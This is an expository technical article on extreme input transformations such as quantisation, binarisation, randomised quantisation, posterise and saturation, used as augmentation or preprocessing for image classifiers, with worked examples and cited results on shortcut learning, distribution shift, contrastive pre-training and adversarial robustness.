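# Extreme input transformations as data augmentation for robust image classifiers

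## Discarding image information before training: the idea and the terms

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, engineers feed it images that people have already labelled, compute a loss (a number that grows as the outputs move away from the right labels), and change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, the network has a rule for assigning labels to pixels. Nothing in this procedure specifies which property of the picture the rule should use, so it can use any pattern that lowers the loss.

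Some of those regularities fail when the images change. One response is to remove information from the training images, and often from the test images too, by reducing them to black and white or a few grey levels, shuffling their pixels, blurring them, or stripping their texture. The hope is that the network then relies on cues that still hold in other images.

### Accuracy, shift and shortcuts

Researchers usually split a collection of labelled images at random, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the other. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images from the same source as the training images. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training images and the images the classifier is used on, caused for example by a different camera or country. Even a mild shift can lower accuracy. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) cites a new test set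 that Recht and colleagues gathered to reproduce the original one for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14% on the new set across a wide range of networks.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so under a distribution shift. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon in one of the other two corners. At least three cues solve this task, namely shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and location. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes appeared in other places, so it had learned location, which solved the training task as well as shape did. Geirhos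 and colleagues also describe a more serious case, in which a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia.

Augmentation transforms some or all training images at random and leaves the test images unchanged, while preprocessing applies the same transformation to every training and test image. The *Image Augmentation* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the usual reason for augmentation, which is that random changes make a model depend less on certain attributes. Random cropping, for instance, makes it depend less on where an object sits. The transformations discussed here are much stronger than most everyday augmentations, meaning that they remove far more of the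 image.

### Quantisation and binarisation

A grey pixel normally takes one of 256 values, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and so occupies 8 bits. Quantisation replaces each value by one of a small number of values. It divides the range into intervals, called bins, and gives all values in one bin the same output. If the K bins have equal width, the quantisation is uniform. With bin width Δ = 256/K and the middle of the bin as the output, the formula is

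q(x) = (⌊x/Δ⌋ + ½) · Δ

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Each pixel can then take K values and needs log₂K bits. Binarisation is quantisation to two values, usually by comparison with a threshold t:

b(x) = 1 if x ≥ t, and b(x) = 0 otherwise

which leaves one bit. Take a row of eight pixels that crosses from a dark, slightly rough surface to a bright, slightly rough one.

| Version of the row | Pixel values | Bits per pixel |
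|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 58, 45, 61, 180, 214, 188, 205 | 8 |
| Uniform, K = 4 (Δ = 64) | 32, 32, 32, 32, 160, 224, 160, 224 | 2 |
| Binarised, t = 128 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Binarised, t = 200 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The four-bin version removes the roughness on the dark side, because all four values fall in the bin from 0 to 63. It exaggerates the roughness on the bright side, where the values straddle the bin boundary at 192 and differences of at most 34 grow to 64. A threshold of 128 keeps only the edge between the two surfaces, while a threshold of 200 loses the true position of the edge and keeps the roughness of the bright side. Quantisation removes differences within a bin and keeps or exaggerates differences across a boundary, so it is only roughly true that it removes texture and keeps shape.

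Wu, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Quantization*, use a more general formula, in which the bins may have unequal widths and the output may be any value in the bin. They say this removes fine detail from photographs and strengthens object boundaries. The effect depends on the number of bins. In their pictures, fewer than three uniform bins destroy a great deal, while fifteen or more make hardly any visible difference. This agrees with *Feature Squeezing* (2017), where photographs at 4 bits per colour channel (16 values) are hard to tell from the originals and visible loss begins below that. *Feature Squeezing* also binarised handwritten digits at half the maximum brightness, and they still looked nearly identical to the 8-bit versions because they are almost black and white to begin with.

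The bits of a pixel also carry different information. *Input Layer Binarization with Bit-Plane Encoding* (2023) splits each 8-bit channel into eight one-bit images, called bit planes, one for each binary digit. The planes for the high digits preserve the spatial layout of the scene. Uniform quantisation with K = 4 keeps the top two planes and deletes the lower six. A colour image has three channels, so this reduces 24 bits per pixel to 6. Converting the image to grey and then binarising it leaves 1 bit per pixel.

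Some software uses a different formula from the one above. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) first scales pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and then computes ⌊x(2ᵇ − 1)⌋/(2ᵇ − 1) for a depth of b bits. At b = 2 the row above becomes four black pixels and four identical light grey ones, with no roughness on either side. At b = 1 every pixel below pure white turns black, including the whole row, unlike with a threshold at mid-grey. Two experiments with the same nominal bit depth may therefore remove different information.

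The toolbox applies its operation during both training and prediction, so the operation is preprocessing. It is meant to defend against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that an attacker chooses to make the classifier misclassify it. Robust accuracy is accuracy on images with such perturbations, up to a stated maximum size. It is a different measure from accuracy under a distribution shift.

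### Why removal cannot add evidence, and how it can still help

Let x be the original image, y its label and z = T(x) the transformed image. Any classifier for z can also be used on x by applying T first, so the best classifier on x is at least as accurate as the best classifier on z. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) states this for any feature computed from an image, and *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves it for two classes. The corresponding statement in information theory is the data processing inequality, I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y), where the mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

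These results concern the optimal classifier, which knows the exact probability of every label given every image. A network trained on a finite sample falls short of that, and Turgeman and Tirer show that the gap leaves room for processing to help even without any shift. In their model each class is a cloud of points in d dimensions. The two clouds have the same spread, and the classifier estimates their centres from N examples per class and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. If S is the squared distance from the midpoint to either centre, divided by the variance, then the probability of error is approximately

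Q( √S / √( (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²) + 1 ) )

where Q(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds a. A projection to k dimensions that preserves the distance between the centres replaces d by k, and this lowers the error for every finite N. Put S = 4 and N = 10. In 1,000 dimensions the formula gives an error of about 30%; after a projection to 100 dimensions, about 10%. A classifier that knew the true centres would err 2.3% of the time in either case. The gain shrinks as the training set grows, and it depends on a projection that throws away noise only. Binarisation of a photograph comes with no such guarantee.

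A distribution shift opens a second and larger gap, because the best rule for the training data may be poor for the data in use. Suppose that two labels are equally common, and that an image's shape and texture each suggest one of them, with independent errors. Shape is right 80% of the time both in training and after the shift, while texture is right 95% of the time in training but only 50%, or chance, after the shift. In training, texture is right and shape is wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of images, and the reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. A classifier that minimises its training errors therefore always follows texture, and its accuracy falls from 95% in training to 50% after the shift. A classifier without access to texture has to use shape and scores 80% in both cases.

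The removal added no evidence. The first classifier could also have learned the rule "follow shape", but nothing in its training data favored that rule over the shortcut. The removal lowered clean accuracy by 15 points and raised accuracy under the shift by 30. If a share p of the images in use come from the shifted source, the two classifiers are equally accurate when 0.95(1 − p) + 0.50p = 0.80, which gives p = 1/3. Below that share, keeping the shortcut gives higher accuracy.

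Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) measured a similar case in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They labelled handwritten digits by whether the digit was below 5, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that predicting the label from the digit could be right only 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training set and 90% in another, but in only 10% of the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. A network trained the same way on greyscale images reached 73.5% and 73.0%. The experimenters knew that colour was the misleading cue because they had designed the data that way.

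In other problems, texture may be the cue that stays reliable after the shift. In the table, the transformation always removes texture, but the stable cue varies. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy in training, then after the shift.

| Shape | Texture | Classifier with both cues | Classifier without texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 | 95, 50 | 95, 50 | 80, 80 |
| 95, 50 | 80, 80 | 95, 50 | 95, 50 |
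| 80, 50 | 95, 95 | 95, 95 | 80, 50 |

In the second row, the two cues swap roles. Removing texture does no measurable harm, because the classifier did not use it anyway, but it deletes the only cue that could have helped under the shift. In the third row, the stable cue is also the stronger one, and removing it reduces the classifier to chance accuracy under a shift it would otherwise have withstood. Clean accuracy does not show whether removal helps or backfires, since it falls by 15 points both in the first row, where removal helps, and in the third, where it backfires.

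Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to two bits of input, one for the digit and one for the colour. They also trained networks on a reversed version in which colour is the stable cue. Converting these reversed images to grey would leave only the digit, which by the two-bit arithmetic would predict the label correctly in about 85% of training images and 10% of test images. In a milder case of their model, the stable cue is right 90% of the time and the unstable one 75 to 80%. Ordinary training then already yields decisions that follow the stable cue, and the unstable cue affects only the confidence of the answer. When the unstable cue's correlation with the label reverses, the squared loss of the ordinary predictor rises from about 0.15 to 0.28, while that of a predictor that ignores the cue stays at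 0.18. Removing the unstable cue in this case doesn't improve accuracy, but it does make the confidence steadier.

Choosing a transformation therefore means assuming how test images will differ from training images, and the right assumption varies by field. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn. Networks for everyday photographs relied mostly on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A network's reliance on a cue doesn't prove that the cue is stable, but it does indicate the fields in which a given transformation will affect networks most.

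### Why augmentation forces less than preprocessing

With preprocessing, the classifier receives only the transformed image T(x), not the original x. If T makes two images identical, the classifier must give them the same label, whatever its weights. If T removes all texture information, the classifier cannot use texture to choose a label.

Augmentation imposes no such constraint. In the case shown in the first row of the table, if half of the training images, chosen at random, lose their texture, a network can use texture where it is present and shape where it is missing. This scores 95% on the unaltered half and 80% on the other, or 87.5% overall, while a network that uses only shape scores 80%. Training therefore favours using both rules, and the two halves are easy to distinguish because a binarised image contains only two pixel values. The test images are all unaltered, so the network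 applies its texture rule to them and scores 95% before the shift and 50% after it, the same as without augmentation. Augmentation can therefore help only if the network does not keep the two rules fully separate, for instance because both use the same early layers. How separate real networks keep them has to be determined by experiment.

The effect of a transformation depends heavily on whether the network can detect it. Suppose that the augmentation replaces an image's texture with that of a randomly chosen image, and the network cannot distinguish the result from an original. If this happens to half the training images, texture indicates the correct class in 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5% of them. This is less than shape achieves, so the best single rule is now to classify by shape. Shape becomes the better rule once more than a third of the images have a swapped texture. Random cropping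 is also hard to detect, because a cropped photograph looks like another photograph, but binarisation and heavy pixel shuffling are easy to detect.

As long as augmentation leaves some training images unaltered, the network still trains on the kind of image used at test time, and its accuracy on clean images need not fall much. Transforming every training image but not the test images creates a distribution shift.

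### Two tasks with different useful cues

Shape is a plausible stable cue for recognizing objects, because a cat keeps its outline in a drawing or in bad light while the look of its fur changes. Standard networks do not always use shape. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, which such networks label "elephant". Researchers dispute how general this preference for texture is. Burgert and colleagues object to tests that set two cues against each other and force a choice. Using their own method, they found that convolutional networks (which pass small filters across the image) relied mainly on shape, though on local pieces of it. If they are right, removing texture addresses only part of the problem.

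The second task is to tell generated images from photographs. The overall shape of an object helps little here, since a good generator draws a cat with a correct outline. Careful dataset builders also pair real and generated images of similar content, so that a detector cannot rely on subject matter. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* that a detector trained on photographs of cars and generated pictures of faces will otherwise learn to separate cars from faces. Much of the remaining evidence lies in generator traces, which are faint regularities in pixel values left by the way a generator builds its images. Many generators enlarge small internal arrays into full-size pictures, which leaves dependencies between neighbouring pixels. Some detectors treat the last three bits of each pixel as noise and search for the trace there. Quantisation to 32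 uniform bins deletes those three bits and is almost invisible in a photograph. A transformation that barely affects an object classifier may therefore remove all the evidence such a detector uses.

Traces can also be shortcuts. According to Xu and colleagues, a standard classifier trained on the output of one generator reaches near-perfect accuracy on that generator but does poorly on an unseen generator, one with no images in the training set. A classifier trained on images from generative adversarial networks, an older family of generators, often does poorly on images from diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step. A trace peculiar to one generator corresponds to texture in the two-cue example, and a trace common to many generators would correspond to shape. A useful transformation would have to remove the generator-specific traces and keep the common ones,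 although both consist of small differences between pixel values.

File formats add another shortcut. In some datasets the photographs were JPEG files, which carry the marks of lossy compression, and the generated images were PNG files, which do not, so a detector can score well by recognising compression. Random JPEG compression of the training images makes this shortcut less reliable, but it compresses the photographs a second time, so the two groups still differ. Images are also compressed, blurred and resized in ordinary circulation, which damages the traces left by image generators as well. In this task, the same operation can therefore be both the augmentation during training and the distribution shift in use.

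## Random quantisation in training on ImageNet

Wu and colleagues randomised the quantiser and used it to augment ImageNet photographs. Their program draws new bins and new output values each time it processes an image. Their networks first learned from photographs without labels, and a simple classifier then learned to name the objects. This limits what the results imply for ordinary training with labels.

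### Learning from two views of one photograph

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task whose answers come from the images themselves. In the contrastive form, a program makes two randomly altered versions of each photograph, called views, and the network turns each view into a list of numbers called features. The loss falls when two views of the same photograph get similar features and views of different photographs get dissimilar ones. If s(a, b) is the similarity between the features of views a and b, a common form of the loss for a view a and its partner b is

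−log( exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, c)/τ) )

where the sum runs over b and over views c of other photographs, and τ is a fixed number that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. MoCo-v3, the method behind most of the results below, works this way. BYOL, which Wu and colleagues also tried, brings the two views together without comparing them to other photographs.

Augmentation matters more here than in ordinary training because it defines the task. If both views keep the same colours, the network can match them by colour without learning anything about objects. To measure what a trained network has learned, researchers freeze its weights and use labelled images to train a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the network's features for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. When the views were plain central crops, equivalent to no augmentation,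 the linear classifier reached 10.1% accuracy on ImageNet.

### The algorithm

For each colour channel of an image, the quantiser works as follows:

1. Find the smallest and largest value in the channel.
2. Draw bin edges at random between them, all positions being equally likely, and sort the edges.
3. For each bin, draw one output value at random from inside the bin.
4. Replace every pixel value in the bin by that output value.

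In symbols, q(x) = yᵢ whenever aᵢ ≤ x < aᵢ₊₁, where the edges a are random and yᵢ is a random number between aᵢ and aᵢ₊₁. The table shows this applied three times to the row of eight pixels used earlier, which crosses from a dark, slightly rough surface to a bright one. There are four bins, and the outer edges are the row's minimum of 40 and maximum of 214.

| Inner edges drawn | Outputs drawn | Resulting row |
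|---|---|---|
| (original) | | 40, 58, 45, 61, 180, 214, 188, 205 |
| 71, 95, 163 | 66, 84, 120, 170 | 66, 66, 66, 66, 170, 170, 170, 170 |
| 52, 130, 196 | 47, 118, 141, 209 | 47, 118, 47, 118, 141, 209, 141, 209 |
| 48, 55, 60 | 44, 50, 56, 97 | 44, 56, 44, 97, 97, 97, 97, 97 |

With bin edges at 71, 95 and 163, only the boundary between the two surfaces remains. With edges at 52, 130 and 196, differences between pixels on the dark side grow from at most 18 to 71, while the step between the surfaces shrinks from 119 to 23. When all three edges fall among the dark values, the boundary moves one pixel to the left. A brighter pixel never ends up darker than one that was originally dimmer, because the bins and their outputs are in the same order. Each of the three colour channels has its own bins, so colours change a good deal, and a grey wall can become tinted.

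The same texture may be prominent in one view of a photograph and absent from the other. The contrastive loss rises whenever the two views get different features, which discourages the model from learning separate rules for altered and unaltered images. Supervised training on a mixture of the two has no such penalty.

### What the randomness contributes

Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, for 100 passes (epochs) through the ImageNet training set and then measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on the validation set. All the runs in the table include random cropping, which cuts out a random part of the photograph and resizes it.

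| Added to random cropping | Accuracy with MoCo-v3 (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0 |
| Fixed uniform quantiser | 54.8 |
| Fixed bins, random output values | 62.6 |
| Random bins, fixed output values | 66.0 |
| Random bins and random output values | 67.9 |
| Colour jitter | 60.1 |
| Full hand-made set | 68.9 |

Colour jitter changes properties such as brightness, contrast and saturation by random amounts. The full hand-made set also includes conversion to grey, blurring and solarisation, which inverts the bright pixels.

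Most of the 17.9-point gain comes from varying the quantiser between views. The fixed quantiser accounts for only 4.8 points. It maps a given colour to the same output in both views, so colour remains a good cue for matching them. Colour jitter fits this explanation. It varies the colours while deleting little detail, and it adds 10.1 points, about twice as much as the fixed quantiser.

Randomised quantisation still beats colour jitter by 7.8 points. This could be because it also deletes fine detail, or because it changes the colours more. The ablation doesn't separate these explanations. Recolouring each channel with a random smooth curve could do so, because it varies the colours as strongly but keeps small differences between pixels.

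The pattern also held with BYOL, where accuracy rose from 49.4% with cropping alone to 61.1% with colour jitter and 67.2% with randomised quantisation, compared with 68.9% for the full set of augmentations. With MoCo-v3 and random cropping, quantisation did better than two general-purpose methods that blend each training image with another, which reached 57.2% and 55.4%. But it could not replace random cropping. Applied to central crops, it reached 42.9%, far above the 10.1% from central crops alone but below the 50.0% from random cropping alone.

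Longer training also raised the 67.9% accuracy, to 71.6% after 300 epochs and 72.1% after 800. One general operation thus comes within a percentage point of a set of operations designed for photographs. No run in the comparison adds quantisation to the full set, so it is unclear whether quantisation teaches the network anything that the other operations do not.

### Why about eight bins work best

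Accuracy peaked at 8 bins, was strong from 5 to 10, and fell on either side. A short calculation shows why the useful range lies in the middle. Suppose a channel spans a range R, and n − 1 random edges divide it into n bins. Two pixel values that differ by d end up in the same bin only if every edge misses the gap between them, which happens with probability

(1 − d/R)ⁿ⁻¹

For R = 255, the table gives the chance that the quantiser erases a difference of 10 grey levels, such as faint texture, and the chance that it erases a difference of 120 levels, such as the outline of a dark object against a light background.

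| Bins | Erases a difference of 10 | Erases a difference of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 53% |
| 5 | 85% | 8% |
| 8 | 76% | 1% |
| 15 | 57% | 0.01% |
| 30 | 31% | almost never |

With two bins, a strong outline disappears from a channel more than half the time. Because each channel has its own bins, an outline with a difference of 120 in every channel vanishes from all three less often, in about 15% of cases. The network then has to match views that may have hardly any structure in common. With one bin, the whole channel becomes a single value. With 30 bins, more than two thirds of even the fine differences remain, so the network can still use them to match the views. Eight bins erase most faint texture and almost no strong outlines. The best choice among 6, 8 and 10 bins also depends on how the network learns, so it cannot be determined from this calculation.

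Hou, Zheng and Gould (2022), in *Learning to Structure an Image with Few Colors and Beyond*, show how the loss of structure affects a classifier. They reduced photographs to a few colours with a standard algorithm that groups similar colours, then gave them to a network trained on unaltered photographs. In their example of a dog, as the number of colours fell towards two, the network failed to find the head, and then the body as well. Two colours in total is a harsher limit than two bins per channel, which allow eight colours.

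A classifier can recognise an image reduced to two colours if the right pixels share each colour. Hou and colleagues trained a second network to assign the colours so that the classifier would still recognise the image. With two or four colours, this network preserved a car's outline, logo, windscreen and wheels, and the classifier recognised the car. Randomly placed bin edges are not chosen to preserve these parts, so random quantisation needs more bins to preserve them reliably.

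The best number of bins also depends on the kind of data. Wu and colleagues used 5 bins for audio and 30 for 3D shapes stored as sets of points. Quantising these points changes their positions, so strong quantisation damages the shape itself.

### Better features and distribution shift

These results show that a linear classifier can recognise ImageNet classes more accurately when it uses features learned with randomised quantisation. The percentages measure accuracy on clean images, and Wu and colleagues did not test the classifiers on corrupted images, drawings or photographs from another source.

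The linear classifier learns from ordinary labelled photographs and can use any shortcut that remains in the features. Quantisation does not move pixels, so it would not remove the location shortcut in the first section's example of stars and moons. It also tends to preserve high-contrast textures. It should make exact colours and faint textures less useful, which could help when a new camera changes them, but this would need to be tested on such images.

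The results also provide little evidence about supervised training. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) lists an accuracy of 76.3% for a ResNet-50 trained with labels and basic augmentation. This is well above the 67.9% here, so the gain from quantisation is relative to other ways of learning without labels.

An experiment with 3D shapes suggests that the advantage may shrink when labels are plentiful. Wu and colleagues pre-trained a network on unlabelled shapes with and without quantisation, then trained the whole network further on labelled ones. With 1% of the labels, quantisation raised accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3%. With all the labels, both versions reached 93.0%, and a network with no pre-training reached 92.9%.

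They also tested the features on datasets other than the one used for pre-training, using DABS, a benchmark covering several kinds of data. Here they quantised the output of a fixed first layer rather than the pixels. Average accuracy on natural images was 32.1%, against 27.9% for a method that blends training examples. On chest X-rays, the scores were 73.4 and 72.4 respectively. These results are evidence that the features transfer, but this is not a test of performance under distribution shift, because a new linear classifier was trained on labelled images from each dataset.

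Later work that uses randomised quantisation in supervised training, or measures its effect on robustness, is hard to find. The closest evidence comes from a milder operation that many supervised training recipes include.

### Posterise in supervised training

Posterise quantises pixel values uniformly by reducing their bit depth. *AutoAugment* (2018) defines it as reducing each pixel to between 4 and 8 bits, or 16 to 256 values per channel. At 8 bits it changes nothing, and even at 4 bits it leaves twice as many values as the best setting for randomised quantisation. For a given bit depth, posterise uses the same bins in every image, like the fixed quantiser that gave the smallest gain in contrastive training.

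*AutoAugment* chose its operations by an automatic search for high accuracy on held-out images. Its policy for ImageNet consists of 25 pairs of operations. Training picks one pair at random for each image and applies each operation in the pair with a set probability. Posterise occurs in four of the pairs, and the listed probabilities imply that the policy posterises about 10% of images. The policy for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, includes posterise in one pair and applies it to about 1% of images. The policy for photographs of house numbers does not include it. Posterise may not have helped on ImageNet, though, because a policy that scores well can include operations that contribute nothing.

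*RandAugment* omits most of the search. It picks a few operations per image from a list of 14, with equal probability, and applies them all at the same strength. On ImageNet this raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.3% to 77.6%, but posterise was only one of the 14 operations. To estimate the effect of each operation, Cubuk and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with random subsets of the list and compared the subsets with and without it. Rotation added 1.3 points on average. Posterise ranked last, lowering accuracy by 0.3 points, and seemed to hurt in subsets of every size.

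A later ablation in *Sample-aware RandAugment* (Xiao, Yu and Yu, 2025) points to the opposite conclusion. The method used the same 14 operations but varied their strength. The strength was random for half of each batch, and for the other half it increased with the network's confidence in recognising the unaltered image. Xiao, Yu and Yu removed one operation at a time and trained a larger network three times without it. Without posterise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.67% to 97.51%, the largest drop for any of the 14. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it fell by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the variation between runs.

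In their ablations, Cubuk and colleagues added posterise to random and often small subsets, at one strength and with no other augmentation, whereas Xiao and colleagues removed it from an otherwise complete list. An operation may do harm when it makes up a large part of a short list but do some good as one of fourteen. Both effects are a few tenths of a point at most, and neither experiment used ImageNet. Such small effects are unsurprising, since Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, found that dropping four random operations from the list barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10.

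*TrivialAugment* applies one random operation at a random strength to each image. Its "wide" version can posterise images down to 2 bits, or four values per channel, which visibly removes detail. On ImageNet, this version raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 77.20% to 78.07%. On CIFAR-100, it reached 84.33%, against 83.54% with the standard range, although a smaller network gained nothing from the wider range. Müller and Hutter widened the ranges of most operations together, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from stronger posterising. The results still show that a policy that includes occasional strong quantisation can improve clean accuracy.

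Comparing published results takes some care because software with the same name can differ. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) reports that the code linked from *RandAugment* uses 16 operations rather than 14. Both lists include posterise, but the code also contains a faulty contrast operation that tends to brighten or darken the image instead of changing its contrast.

### Posterise in tests of robustness

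Researchers have also tested networks trained with posterise on altered images, but posterise was always part of a larger policy. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) put each image through three random chains of one to three operations, which could include posterise. They averaged the results with random weights and then mixed in the original image. They also added a loss term that penalises the network for classifying the original and two such mixtures differently. They tested on 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, and left similar operations out of the training.

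On the damaged CIFAR-10 images, the average error of four networks fell from 29.0% to 12.5%. Little of this can be due to posterise, because the *AutoAugment* policy, with the overlapping operations removed in the same way, lowered the error only to 26.0%. The mixing and the extra loss term are therefore more likely to explain the improvement than the list of operations. Averaging a posterised picture with the original also restores many of the intermediate pixel values, so the network seldom trains on a purely posterised image. Like the contrastive loss in the work of Wu and colleagues, the extra term penalises the network for treating altered and unaltered versions differently, but it does so in labelled training.

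*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared *RandAugment*, *AugMix* and other methods on corrupted images, adversarial perturbations and domain shifts. Every method that produced at least some images close to the originals improved overall robustness over training without it. A method that changes the style of images produced none close to the originals and did not improve robustness. This suggests that a quantiser with a varying number of bins might do better than one that always uses very few, but the comparison did not include randomised quantisation.

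Posterise can also reduce some kinds of robustness. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) lists it among the operations that significantly lowered robust accuracy in networks trained on adversarial perturbations of CIFAR-10 images.

*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), a recent example from industrial inspection, trains a classifier to separate normal images from synthetic faulty ones and tests it after the camera zooms out or the brightness changes. The augmentations include blur, noise, compression and a step that either embosses or posterises the image. A second version of the training omits the zoom and brightness operations because they overlap with the tests, and the paper bases its conclusions about robustness on that version. Both versions keep the emboss-or-posterise step, so comparing them does not show how much posterising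 contributes.

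## Binarised digits and saturated photographs under adversarial training

Posterising some of the training images lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Much harsher quantisation, applied to every training and test image, can raise robust accuracy a great deal, depending on whether the attacker changes the image before or after quantisation.

### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An attacker who knows a network's weights can compute how its loss responds to each pixel. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

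x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. Both attacks may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in this section unless stated otherwise, so ε = 8/255 is a change of eight grey levels, which is hard to see in a photograph.

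At each step, adversarial training attacks the current batch of images and trains the network on the attacked versions with their correct labels. This takes far more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, since a stronger attack might cause more errors.

### Which pixels survive a threshold

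Suppose that ε = 0.3 and that the classifier first binarises the image at a threshold of 0.5. A black pixel, at 0, can rise to at most 0.3, and the threshold returns it to 0. A white pixel, at 1, can fall to at most 0.7 and returns to 1, so the perturbation disappears in both cases. A mid-grey pixel at 0.45 can rise to 0.75 and come out as 1 instead of 0, which turns a change of 0.3 into a change of 1. *Feature Squeezing* lists values below 0.20 and from 0.80 up as safe. It also describes the worst case, a picture whose pixels all lie at 0.49 or 0.51. The picture looks plain grey, but an attacker can make the threshold turn it into any black-and-white image.

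More bins mean more boundaries to cross. With K bins there are K − 1 boundaries, and a pixel is exposed if it lies within ε of one of them. If all pixel values were equally common, the exposed share would be about

2ε(K − 1)

up to a maximum of 100%. For ε = 8/255 this gives 6% of values with two bins, 44% with eight (the number that worked best for learning features on ImageNet) and 94% with sixteen. Fewer bins therefore expose fewer pixels, but each exposed pixel can change by more.

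### Saturating photographs and smoothing digits

Most pixels in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, are nearly black or white, while those in CIFAR-10 photographs take values across the whole range. Robust accuracy is much higher on MNIST, even under far larger perturbations. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested whether the pixel values themselves contribute to this gap by making each dataset's pixel values more like the other's.

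For the photographs they used an operation called saturation, which pushes each value towards 0 or 1:

s(x) = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At level p = 2 the image is unchanged, and as p grows the pixel values move towards 0 or 1. At p = 16, a fairly bright pixel with x = 0.7 has 2x − 1 = 0.4. Raising 0.4 to the power 1/8 gives 0.892, so s(x) = 0.5 + 0.892/2 = 0.946. A pixel at 0.3 goes to 0.054. At p = ∞ every value becomes 0 or 1, which binarises each colour channel.

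Ding and colleagues trained one set of networks normally and another adversarially, with ε = 8/255 and ten attack steps. All accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Saturation level | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (values pulled towards grey) | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| 2 (original) | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
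| 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| 64 | 89.6 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| 256 | 83.0 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
| ∞ (binarised) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

Between the original images and level 16, robust accuracy rises by 36 points, while clean accuracy falls by between 5 and 6 points. The paper's main text gives a robust accuracy of 79.7% and a clean accuracy of 80.0% for this range, but its detailed results show those values only at the highest levels. From level 16 on, the attack changes fewer than 2% of the network's answers, so nearly all the remaining errors are ones the network also makes without the attack. Robust accuracy also rose in a much smaller network, from 35.0% on the original images to 69.2% on binarised ones.

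With ordinary training, accuracy drops little up to saturation level 16, but it is down to 89.6% at level 64 and falls steeply after that. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to lost information. With full binarisation, ordinary and adversarial training give almost the same clean accuracy, about 15 points below that of ordinary training on the original photographs.

Smoothing the digits had the opposite effect to binarising them. Ding and colleagues averaged each pixel with its neighbours and kept the larger of the average and the original value, which puts a grey fringe around each stroke. At an attack size of 0.3, robust accuracy was 98.1% on binarised digits, 95.1% on the originals and 83.1% at the strongest smoothing. Ordinary networks scored between 98.5% and 99.3% on all the versions, so the digits were about equally easy to classify.

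For binarised digits, one training method also guarantees that at most 3% of test images are misclassified under any attack within the allowed size, with a clean accuracy of 97.65%. For the original digits, the same method could only guarantee a limit of 37.7%.

Robust accuracy can rise even when the classes become harder to tell apart. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of 92.7% and adversarial training a robust accuracy of 65.3%. Ding and colleagues then ran an edge detector over the pictures, reducing them to thin lines with only two pixel values. Clean accuracy with ordinary training fell to 88.3%, but robust accuracy with adversarial training rose to 86.6%.

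### What the saturation result applies to

Ding and colleagues treated each saturated or smoothed collection as a new dataset, training and testing on the same version. The attacker perturbed the image after the transformation. The 79.4% is therefore robust accuracy on saturated photographs, not a gain on ordinary ones.

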